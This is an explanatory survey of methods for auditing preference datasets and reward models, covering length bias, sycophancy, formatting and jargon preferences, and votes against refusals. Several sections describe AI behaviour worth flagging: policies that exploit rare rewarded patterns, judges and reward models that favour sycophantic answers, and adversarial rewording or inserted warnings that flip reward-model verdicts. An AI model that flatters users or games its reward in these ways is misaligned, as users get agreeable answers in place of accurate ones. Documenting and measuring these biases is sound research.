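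On HaluEval's question-answering data, ChatGPT could tell correct answers from made-up ones only 62.6% of the time. Li and colleagues suggested that models did badly because the two kinds of answer looked so similar. Yet Turner and Kurzeja found that labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as made up, and the rest as correct, is right 93.3% of the time. ChatGPT clearly wasn't using that rule, so its low score doesn't show that the data are free of shortcuts. A model trained on the data could easily learn the rule.

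Other benchmarks can inherit the problem. Of HaluBench's 14,900 examples, 10,000 come from HaluEval, and the six features predict the labels of those 10,000 with an AUC of 0.971.

The medical benchmark *MedHallu* (2025) has 10,000 questions with hallucinated answers, and it used votes from several models to avoid depending on the quirks of one. The audit still gave an AUC of 0.821. Word count alone reached 0.710, so length explains only part of the leak. By contrast, the commonsense benchmark PIQA had an AUC of 0.509, very close to chance.

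Length can also bias the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined tests of hallucination detectors. These tests often count an answer as wrong if it shares too little wording with a reference answer. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is one word and a model gives that word in a correct ten-word sentence, the shares are 1 and 0.1. The combined score is 0.18, below the usual cut-off of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. When GPT-4o mini judged correctness instead, the AUC of one detector fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one dataset. Simple statistics based on answer length often did as well as elaborate detectors.

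### Limits of the cleaned set

Audit-Prune produced TruthfulQA-476 by removing pairs until the six-feature AUC was low, so the final AUC of 0.528 is not an independent test of whether the set is clean. Namjoo and colleagues say that a low AUC doesn't prove the set is free of leaks, since richer features, or patterns that depend on the question, could still reveal the labels.

In their own test on SNLI, the six features reached an AUC of only 0.591, although fastText had correctly predicted 67% of the labels. None of the six would detect giveaway words such as "sleeping". We therefore can't infer from the low AUC on TruthfulQA-476 how well a model like Qwen3-4B would do on it if it saw only the answer choices.

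An earlier attempt to fix another benchmark failed in the same way. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense, and models could answer many of its items from the options alone. Another team released a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did worse when prompted with only the options. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options alone, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

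## Testing single features against the label

A partial-input test can show that the label leaks without showing where. To find the source, an auditor can take one feature at a time, such as a phrase or a bulleted list, and count how often the response that contains it wins. This can reveal patterns too rare to noticeably affect an average.

### The test for one feature

The standard version comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, who compare a feature's record with what chance would produce:

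z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the feature, p is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if feature and label were unrelated. The result, z, is the gap between p and p₀ in standard errors.

In preference data, p₀ is 0.5, and n should include only the pairs in which exactly one response has the feature, since a feature that both responses share can't explain why annotators chose one over the other. Suppose 400 pairs have the phrase "I hope this helps" in exactly one response, and annotators chose that response 60% of the time. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so z is 4.0. With 900 such pairs and the same 60% rate, the standard error falls to 1.67 points and z rises to 6.0.

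In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, those 900 barely change any average. If responses with the phrase were 20 words longer than the responses they were paired with, the gap in mean length between chosen and rejected responses would change by about 0.04 words. A classifier that picked the response with the phrase in those 900 pairs and guessed on the rest would be right 50.09% of the time. But a policy can add the phrase to every answer it writes, so a pattern that is rare in the data can become common in the model's output.

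An auditor who tests 10,000 phrases at the usual 5% level should expect about 500 to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the level by the number of tests. For 10,000 phrases, |z| must then exceed about 4.56. A phrase with a 60% win rate needs about 520 pairs to reach that threshold, so it passes with 900 pairs but not with 400. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features, which suits an auditor who plans to inspect each one.

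A large z means a tilt is probably real, but the tilt may still be small. With a million pairs, a win rate of 50.3% gives a z of 6. The formula also assumes the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. If a developer turns each choice among four responses into three pairs, all three share the same winner, which can make z up to 1.7 times too large.

Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, using a p₀ of one third because the dataset has three labels. They found many more words with a statistically significant link to a label than earlier studies had reported. Those studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset depends only on p. This puts words that occur only once at the top and common words with a slight bias toward one label much lower. For sentences labelled "possibly true", the words with the highest z were "for" and "to", which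 fits the SNLI writers' habit of adding purpose clauses.

A simple model explains why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a word goes equally well with two labels, but a writer discards a fraction r of the examples that pair it with the label that seems less natural. For every example left with the natural label, 1 − r are left with the other, so the natural label's share is 1/(2 − r). If r is one third, the share is 60%. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but z grows with the square root of n, so a larger dataset made in the same way has more detectable artifacts.

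### Response length

Researchers have studied length more than any other feature of preference data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer response won in three datasets. It won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people judged answers to general questions, and 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on technical answers decided the winner. It won 63.1% of the time in RLCD, where a model was told to write both a better and a worse response. Even the WebGPT rate, the closest of the three to 50%, gives a z of about 16, because the dataset has 19,600 pairs.

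The reward models trained on this data depended on length more than one would expect from those win rates. Across several responses to the same prompt, score and length had a correlation of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack. WebGPT had the strongest correlation even though its labels favored longer responses the least. When Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO and compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

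They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the real reward model. Results were similarly close on the other two datasets. They acknowledge that the judges may themselves have been biased towards length, and that length can be legitimate to reward because longer answers may be more informative.

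Those experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but the bias persists. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical cases were systematically longer than losing ones, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, reports nearly equal average lengths, 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, and concludes that length alone can't distinguish them. Similar averages are weaker evidence than a count of how often the longer response won.

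### Several named features at once

Features tend to occur together. A longer response often has more headings, more examples and more facts, so a separate test for each will flag them all. A regression estimates how much each feature adds when the others stay the same.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) did this for SciArena, in which 102 researchers compared AI answers to scientific questions. The paper's regression on 12,249 comparisons included length, several properties of the citations, how much content the other answer lacked, and which models wrote the answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in relative length changed the chance of winning by −1.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 102 researchers preferred answers with more varied sources (+1.8 points) but fewer citations overall (−3.5 points). Some AI judges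 given the same pairs, including Gemma and Qwen models, strongly preferred longer answers.

This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because the regression separates the effect of length from that of unique content. A longer answer usually contains something the shorter one lacks, and the regression counts that as unique content, which was worth 4.2 points. The −1.2 is therefore the effect of extra length that adds no content, whereas Singhal and colleagues counted every win by a longer response, whatever the reason. Experts may also be less impressed by length than other annotators.

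The best-known regression of this kind is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Its authors took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 readable features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave a value φ of +1, 0 or −1, and the regression learned a weight α for each feature:

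P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

On held-out pairs, this formula predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 points, but four features worth 6 points each, all favouring the same response, raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 72%.

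Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also raised a response's chances of being preferred. Sharma and colleagues split agreement into two features, for beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user only implied, but reported the combined effect because the features overlapped too much for the regression to separate their effects reliably. The near-tie in accuracy doesn't prove that the large model used the same 23 features. And if GPT-4 tended to call the longer response more truthful, some of the weight on truthfulness reflects length.

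Findeis and colleagues also have an AI model compare responses on named traits, but they score one trait at a time. Their measure, called strength, multiplies how often a trait separates the two responses by how far its win rate departs from chance:

strength = relevance × 2 × (win rate − 0.5)

On votes from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, wordiness 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. These figures don't show that voters care more about formatting than about correctness, because strength also depends on how often the two answers differ on a trait. A trait that differs in 30% of pairs and is favored in 75% of those has a strength of 0.15, as does one that differs in every pair and is favored in 57.5%. Correctness may have a lower strength simply because both answers are often equally correct.

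### Features that nobody named

All of these methods need a list of suspected features to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) describes a way to draw up that list from the data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that encodes its input as numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the input from them. Because so few of the numbers can be nonzero at once, each tends to correspond to one recognisable property.

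1. An embedding model converts each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a record of how the two differ. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. This step doesn't use the labels.
2. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes in words what distinguishes the two responses. A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its answers don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, after a Bonferroni correction, Movva and colleagues drop the feature.
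3. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects the chance of winning, holding the difference in word count fixed.

The first two steps are useful even before anyone has paid for labels, because they show which preferences a dataset could reveal. If both responses always share a trait, the labels can't show whether people like it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model that was told to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

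Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena (the newer name for Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a collection of Reddit posts, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. These are some of the effects they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
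| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

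Some datasets contradict each other. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. A developer who merges such datasets may end up with a weak average preference that matches none of the sources.

The features capture much but not all of what predicts the labels. Across the datasets, they reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons that some Community Alignment annotators had written down. At least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. However, opposite preferences on different prompts can still cancel out, because the method gives each feature only one weight per dataset.

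### Votes against refusals

When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found that one response rightly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response.

A reward model trained on these votes picked the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, still below half, with no significant change in its other scores. This experiment shows the effect of changing those labels, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation.

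The same votes affect LMArena's public ranking of language models. With the labels reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

### Patterns written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses GPT-4o to propose candidate surface patterns from small batches of examples, shown without their labels. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. For example, a line might check whether a response has more than three bullet points. The code takes almost no time to run on a whole dataset and always gives the same answer for the same text.

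The program then tests each pattern on 70% of the examples. It uses Fisher's exact test, which remains accurate when counts are small, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It keeps only the patterns that pass again on the other 30%. Later stages test whether a trained model relies on those patterns.

Patterns can reveal associations with the label that rankings of single words miss. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults. The ten patterns from UNMASK included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, and covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's makers had marked by hand.

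Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on the six parts of RewardBench 2:

| Part | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Request for personal information, met with a refusal phrase | chosen | 161 |
| Safety | "Sorry" or another apology | chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
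| Factuality | Section headings | chosen | 2.8 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the pattern. In the Focus part, 82% of responses over 300 words were rejected, and an odds ratio of 6.4 implies about 42% for shorter responses. This reverses the usual length bias, so a reward model that simply scored shorter answers higher would do well there.

If an apology is as strong a sign of the right answer as the Safety result suggests, a reward model can raise its safety score by favouring refusals in general, without getting better at telling which requests should be refused. Some of the 37-point gain from relabelling may have come about this way.

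None of the 95 candidate patterns passed in the part that tests precise instruction-following. The data may have no surface cues, or it may have cues that are hard to express in a line of code, such as tone or topic. Ravuru and Srivastava did not check whether any reward model relies on the patterns they found in RewardBench 2.

### Which correlations are faults

A z-test flags both insults and the names of religions as correlated with toxicity, though only insults are good evidence that a comment is toxic. Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, all correlations between single features and labels are spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature should carry any information about the label. In their example, most film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are positive, but the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader judges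 the whole sentence. They accept that a developer who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the word, but they object to counting that success as understanding.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply that this standard misses some shortcuts. Their toy dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the dataset passes the single-word test. A model could still memorise the four phrases, learn that "very good" is always positive, and get "not very good" wrong. Balancing all combinations of words as well would leave the model nothing to learn.

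They also think the standard rules out correlations worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows this can fill in what a text leaves unsaid. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, but a model without it would understand less. This is one reason they oppose balancing away every correlation.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, treats a correlation between a feature and the label as spurious in the causal sense if changing the feature would not change the label. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" appear more often in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. The label depends on the adjective but not on the food, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious. That correlation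 is also more likely to fail in other data, since another group of reviewers might dislike pizza but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint.

A label can also depend on a word that doesn't correlate with it. If writers negated half of their sentences, "delicious" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, and a z-test would show no correlation. Yet replacing the word could still reverse a sentence's meaning. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify the harmful correlations from counts alone, without knowing something about the task.

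Many features fall between "pizza" and "amazing". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on, and argues that partial dependence is more common in language tasks. Negation is an example of partial dependence. Adding "not" often changes the right answer, but a model that treats the word as proof of a contradiction will make mistakes.

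Eisenstein's approach is the most practical of the three for an auditor. The z-test produces a list of candidate features, and the auditor then asks, for each one, whether changing only that feature would change the correct label.

### Correlations that people value

The strict standard that no single feature should predict the label makes little sense for preference data, and Gardner and colleagues proposed it only for language understanding. If no single feature predicted which response people chose, the dataset would record no general preference for correct, clear or polite answers. Eisenstein's question still works, but it needs rewording because the only right answer for a preference is the one the dataset is meant to record. The auditor can ask whether the dataset's makers would want the choice to change if only the feature being tested changed.

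Whether to reverse votes against refusals depends on the purpose of the dataset. Someone studying what LMArena's users like should leave those votes as they are. Someone using them to train an assistant for the public has good reason to reverse the worst ones, but would then be replacing the voters' judgement with their own.

A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from a sensible preference. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability carries a 34-point penalty. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Hostility to the subject is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The annotators were right to mark down off-topic remarks, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including when a user asks about it.

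Agreement with the user raises the same problem, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined it in detail. They argue that agreement is only a fault when the user's claim calls for correction. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. For each type of claim, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

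| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much weaker for invalid claims than for valid ones, as it should be. Sharma and colleagues' finding on the same dataset therefore looks less alarming, because much of the agreement annotators rewarded may have been deserved. On Chatbot Arena, voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Some of these groups may be small, because the cut-off was 100 comparisons. At that size the standard error is roughly 7 points, so the −2.3 could easily be due to chance, but the +23.4 is unlikely to be.

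Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset in which most user claims are valid can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. This can happen even if every label is correct. To prevent it, the dataset would also need enough pairs in which the user is mistaken and the better response says so.

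## Changing one property and scoring again

Correlations in a dataset show what a reward model could have learned, but not what a particular model did learn. Comparing the model's scores on existing responses doesn't show this either. If negative responses get lower scores than positive ones but also contain more typos, the model may be penalising only the typos. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use this example to argue that an auditor should change the property directly and score the response again.

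This produces a contrast pair: two texts that differ in one chosen property and are otherwise as alike as possible. If y₁ is the version with the property and y₀ is the version without it, the effect of the property is the average, over many prompts x, of

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

The idea comes from research on language understanding. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues published contrast sets, in which experts made small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. Around the same time, Kaushik and colleagues paid people to edit film reviews and sentence pairs just enough to reverse their labels. Models trained on the originals did badly on the edited versions. Audits of reward models more often use edits that should not change which response is better.

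### Regression on a model's scores

Regression takes less work than editing, but it can adjust only for the features included in it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tried both. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then regressed a reward model's scores on the labels. On a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, harmless responses scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, and eloquent responses 0.81 points higher than others. An earlier version of the model, which had not been trained on HH-RLHF, had scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower.

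Another language model then changed the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features tracked, only positivity had a detectable effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. Changes in eloquence had no detectable effect, despite its coefficient in the regression, but about 1,600 pairs may have been too few to reveal one.

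Before any rewriting, the reward model had scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response, they matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Some of the human choices may be mistaken, or the two models may share a bias. Contrast pairs avoid some of this ambiguity because the auditor knows what the edit was meant to change.

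### How often and how far

An auditor can measure how often an edit raises the score and how far it moves the score. These two measures can differ greatly, as Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* when they put a statement of identity before a response. They trained Llama 2 7B as a reward model on legal advice from Reddit, with answers ranked by users' votes, and it reached 79% accuracy. When they added "I am a woman" to the start of each response, the model scored the edited copy higher than the original 98.8% of the time.

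They then added the sentence only to the worse answer in each pair. Accuracy fell by 18 points, but the reward model still ranked most pairs correctly. The sentence raised the score of almost every answer, but usually not by enough to outweigh the other differences between the two answers.

Only part of that bonus is about gender. "I am a man" also beat no statement 93% of the time, so the reward model seems to favour personal statements in general. Comparing the two statements directly is more informative, and the woman's version beat the man's 90% of the time. A neutral statement of the same form, such as "I am a commuter," would help separate the effect of identity from the effect of any opening remark.

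Kumar and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. Before training, the language models differed in which identities they preferred. After training on the Reddit data, all the models they compared favoured "woman" over "man" and "black" over "white" or "hispanic". This convergence suggests that the bias came mainly from the data. On HH-RLHF, whose responses were machine-written, the reward models favoured having no statement.

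Held-out accuracy would not have revealed how much the gender statements affected each model. Three of the reward models had accuracies between 79.35% and 79.48% on the legal advice data, but the statements shifted their accuracy by averages of 6, 11 and 14 points.

### Five habits of chatbot prose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five properties in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They illustrate each with an answer about the benefits of exercise:

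| Property | Example of the edit |
|---|---|
| Length | A 10-word sentence grows to 41 words |
| Structure | The benefits become a numbered list |
| Jargon | "Healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis" |
| Sycophancy | The answer opens by praising the question |
| Vagueness | A specific claim about visceral fat becomes "helps with weight" |

Each property had 100 queries. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy stated an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and those for vagueness asked about research on language technology. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to strengthen the property, then rewrote that version to weaken the property again. The two rewrites formed the contrast pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

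Bharadwaj and colleagues report skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the property, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's.

Four reward models trained on the Skywork data preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time. Their strongest preference was for the structured version, at 89.5%, but people preferred it about as often. Across the five properties, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

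Reward models and people can have similar skews but judge individual pairs differently. On sycophancy, they preferred the more agreeable version at similar rates but disagreed on about 41% of pairs. On jargon, they disagreed on more than half. If they had chosen independently of each other at the rates above, they would have disagreed on 49%.

Three language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

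The human verdicts are also uncertain. After excluding ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues were left with 89 length pairs, on which agreement averaged 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. This implies that the three annotators were unanimous on only 14 pairs, about as many as random votes among "first", "second" and "tie" would produce. Some of the reward models' apparent errors on length are therefore probably due to noise in the human majority votes. The annotators agreed much more often on vagueness, but they were three of the paper's authors and knew what the study was testing.

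### From the training data to the model

In the Skywork training data, the preferences for these properties were modest. Responses with list-style structure won 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it. On the contrast pairs, having more of a property correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

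The figures for structure don't establish amplification. A reward model that had learned only the bonus of up to 0.64 points implied by that win rate would still choose the structured version in every perfect contrast pair, because the two versions would differ in nothing else. A skew of 89.5% is therefore possible without amplification. To detect amplification, an auditor would need to compare the size of the score gap with 0.64.

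The jargon figures are stronger evidence of a shortcut. Responses with jargon may have won slightly more often in the training data because they also had more substance. When the edits held the substance roughly constant, people usually preferred the version without jargon, but the reward models scored the version with jargon higher almost half the time. The models had apparently learned to reward the jargon itself.

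### Style against correctness

A preference for style does the most damage when it makes a wrong answer beat a right one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, the test that Wang and colleagues used for their NVIDIA models, measure this directly. For each prompt, they prepared a correct and an incorrect response and produced three versions of each: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. A reward model then compares every correct version with every incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons:

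- **Easy (three comparisons):** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal (three comparisons):** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard (three comparisons):** the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

The average over all nine can hide opposite biases:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
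| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The last two models have almost the same average. But the Qwen model often chose the more elaborate response even when that response was wrong, while SOLAR did better when the correct response was the plainer one.

The Skywork model had the highest average in 2024, but on hard comparisons, style still pushed its accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard mathematics comparisons, its accuracy was 28.4%.

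Newer reward models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a series whose smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.8% on hard comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists 93.5% for the strongest model in the series, which trained on 40 million preference pairs. But training on the older data still produces the same problem. In the same paper, a Gemma 2 9B model trained on the Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined scored 87.6% on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones.

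### Harmless rewording

An auditor can also reword responses without choosing a property in advance. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. Most of the changes affect both responses in a pair, so the ranking should stay the same even if an edit makes the text a little worse.

A reward model's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from over 95% to 73% when researchers swapped the typeset boxes and headings that give away the answers. Its original score had evidently depended partly on the layout.

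Ordinary paraphrasing had a smaller effect, lowering the accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. These drops understate how many verdicts changed, because a paraphrase can also turn a wrong verdict into a right one. If 10% of verdicts became wrong and 4% became right, accuracy would fall by 6 points even though 14% of verdicts had changed.

Deliberately searching for reversals finds far more of them. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a program identified the words that most affected the difference between the two responses' scores, and GPT-4o reworded those passages without changing their meaning. The program repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the worse response scored higher. On HH-RLHF pairs that three reward models had originally ranked correctly, it reversed 38 to 53% of the rankings.

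The program kept trying until it succeeded, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary rewording. They still matter for training because reinforcement learning also searches for responses with high scores.

The same paper tested a simpler edit, adding a warning to the better response (for example, that it is harmful or misleading) and an endorsement to the worse one. This reversed 33 to 76% of the verdicts. It is a less convincing test of harmless changes, because a reader could reasonably trust an answer less with such a warning.

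### Edits that change quality

Many properties are hard to change without making the response better or worse. In the exercise example, the 41-word version adds a recommendation to get at least 30 minutes of activity a day. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so it has more jargon as well as more words. RM-Bench has a similar problem. Its concise chat responses are summaries averaging 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while the detailed correct ones average 351 and include information that the summaries leave out.

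Human votes on the same pairs can reveal such changes. If people clearly prefer one version, the edit altered something they value, and a skew of 50% is no longer the right target for the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared the reward models with people instead of expecting the models to be indifferent.

Another control uses questions whose answers anyone can check. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) prepared three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a short correct one, a long correct one and an incorrect one about as long as the short one. A reward model should prefer either correct solution to the incorrect one. An older model was much more likely to do so when the correct solution was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected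 training data to reduce the preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

Some edits should change the score, so the auditor has to decide in advance whether each should raise or lower it. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can identify the correct answer should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. But all five models they tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

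Revel and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each rewritten text was to the original, and analysed only pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same. Such controls catch large changes but can miss a single altered fact.

### Editors with habits of their own

When a language model makes the edits, it often changes things it wasn't asked to change. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by testing whether a film review's score depends on its beginning with a vowel, which should have no effect. They added typos to 30% of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that the initial vowel had lowered the score by two points.

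Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them shows, correctly, that starting with a vowel has no effect. As typos became more common across the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from it. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

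When Reber and colleagues applied the method to well-known reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. Part of the apparent length bias came from other differences between those responses.

The method assumes that the editor's side effects are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the property under test. The first assumption fails if, for example, an editor lengthens text when adding jargon but doesn't shorten it when removing jargon.

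An auditor can look for side effects by comparing the scores of the original responses with those of the twice-rewritten ones. The scores would match if the editor had changed only the chosen property. When Reber and colleagues tried this with sentiment on HH-RLHF, the scores did not match, so a single rewrite would have given a biased estimate.

The editor's writing style can matter too, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise text that resembles the output of particular language models. Repeating the edits with a second editor helps to reveal this. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a classifier detected GPT-4o's paraphrases from a reward model's internal activity with 94.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing style.

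Bharadwaj and colleagues print the same instruction, word for word, for removing structure and for removing sycophancy. This may be only a copying mistake in the appendix. But if GPT-4o, the editor, did receive that instruction, the structure pairs do not isolate structure.

### Properties nobody edited

A reward model can pass every test in an audit and still rely on a property that the auditor never changed. For example, a pair of texts about exercise can reveal a preference for lists, but not a preference for women's statements over men's. The five properties in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also come from single-turn English queries, and sycophancy may look different in a long conversation.

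If general rewording reverses some pairs and the auditor can't explain why, the audit may be missing a property. The auditor can read the reversed pairs, look for a pattern and build contrast pairs to test it. Movva and colleagues' method, which lists features found in the data, can also suggest candidate properties.

The average effect can also hide the influence of a property that the auditor did edit. Suppose a reward model has learned opposite length preferences for factual and advice prompts, and they cancel out. Lengthening the answers will then have an average effect of zero and a skew of 50%, the same as for a model that ignores length but has some random noise in its scores. But the individual score differences will be large in both directions for the first model and close to zero for the second.

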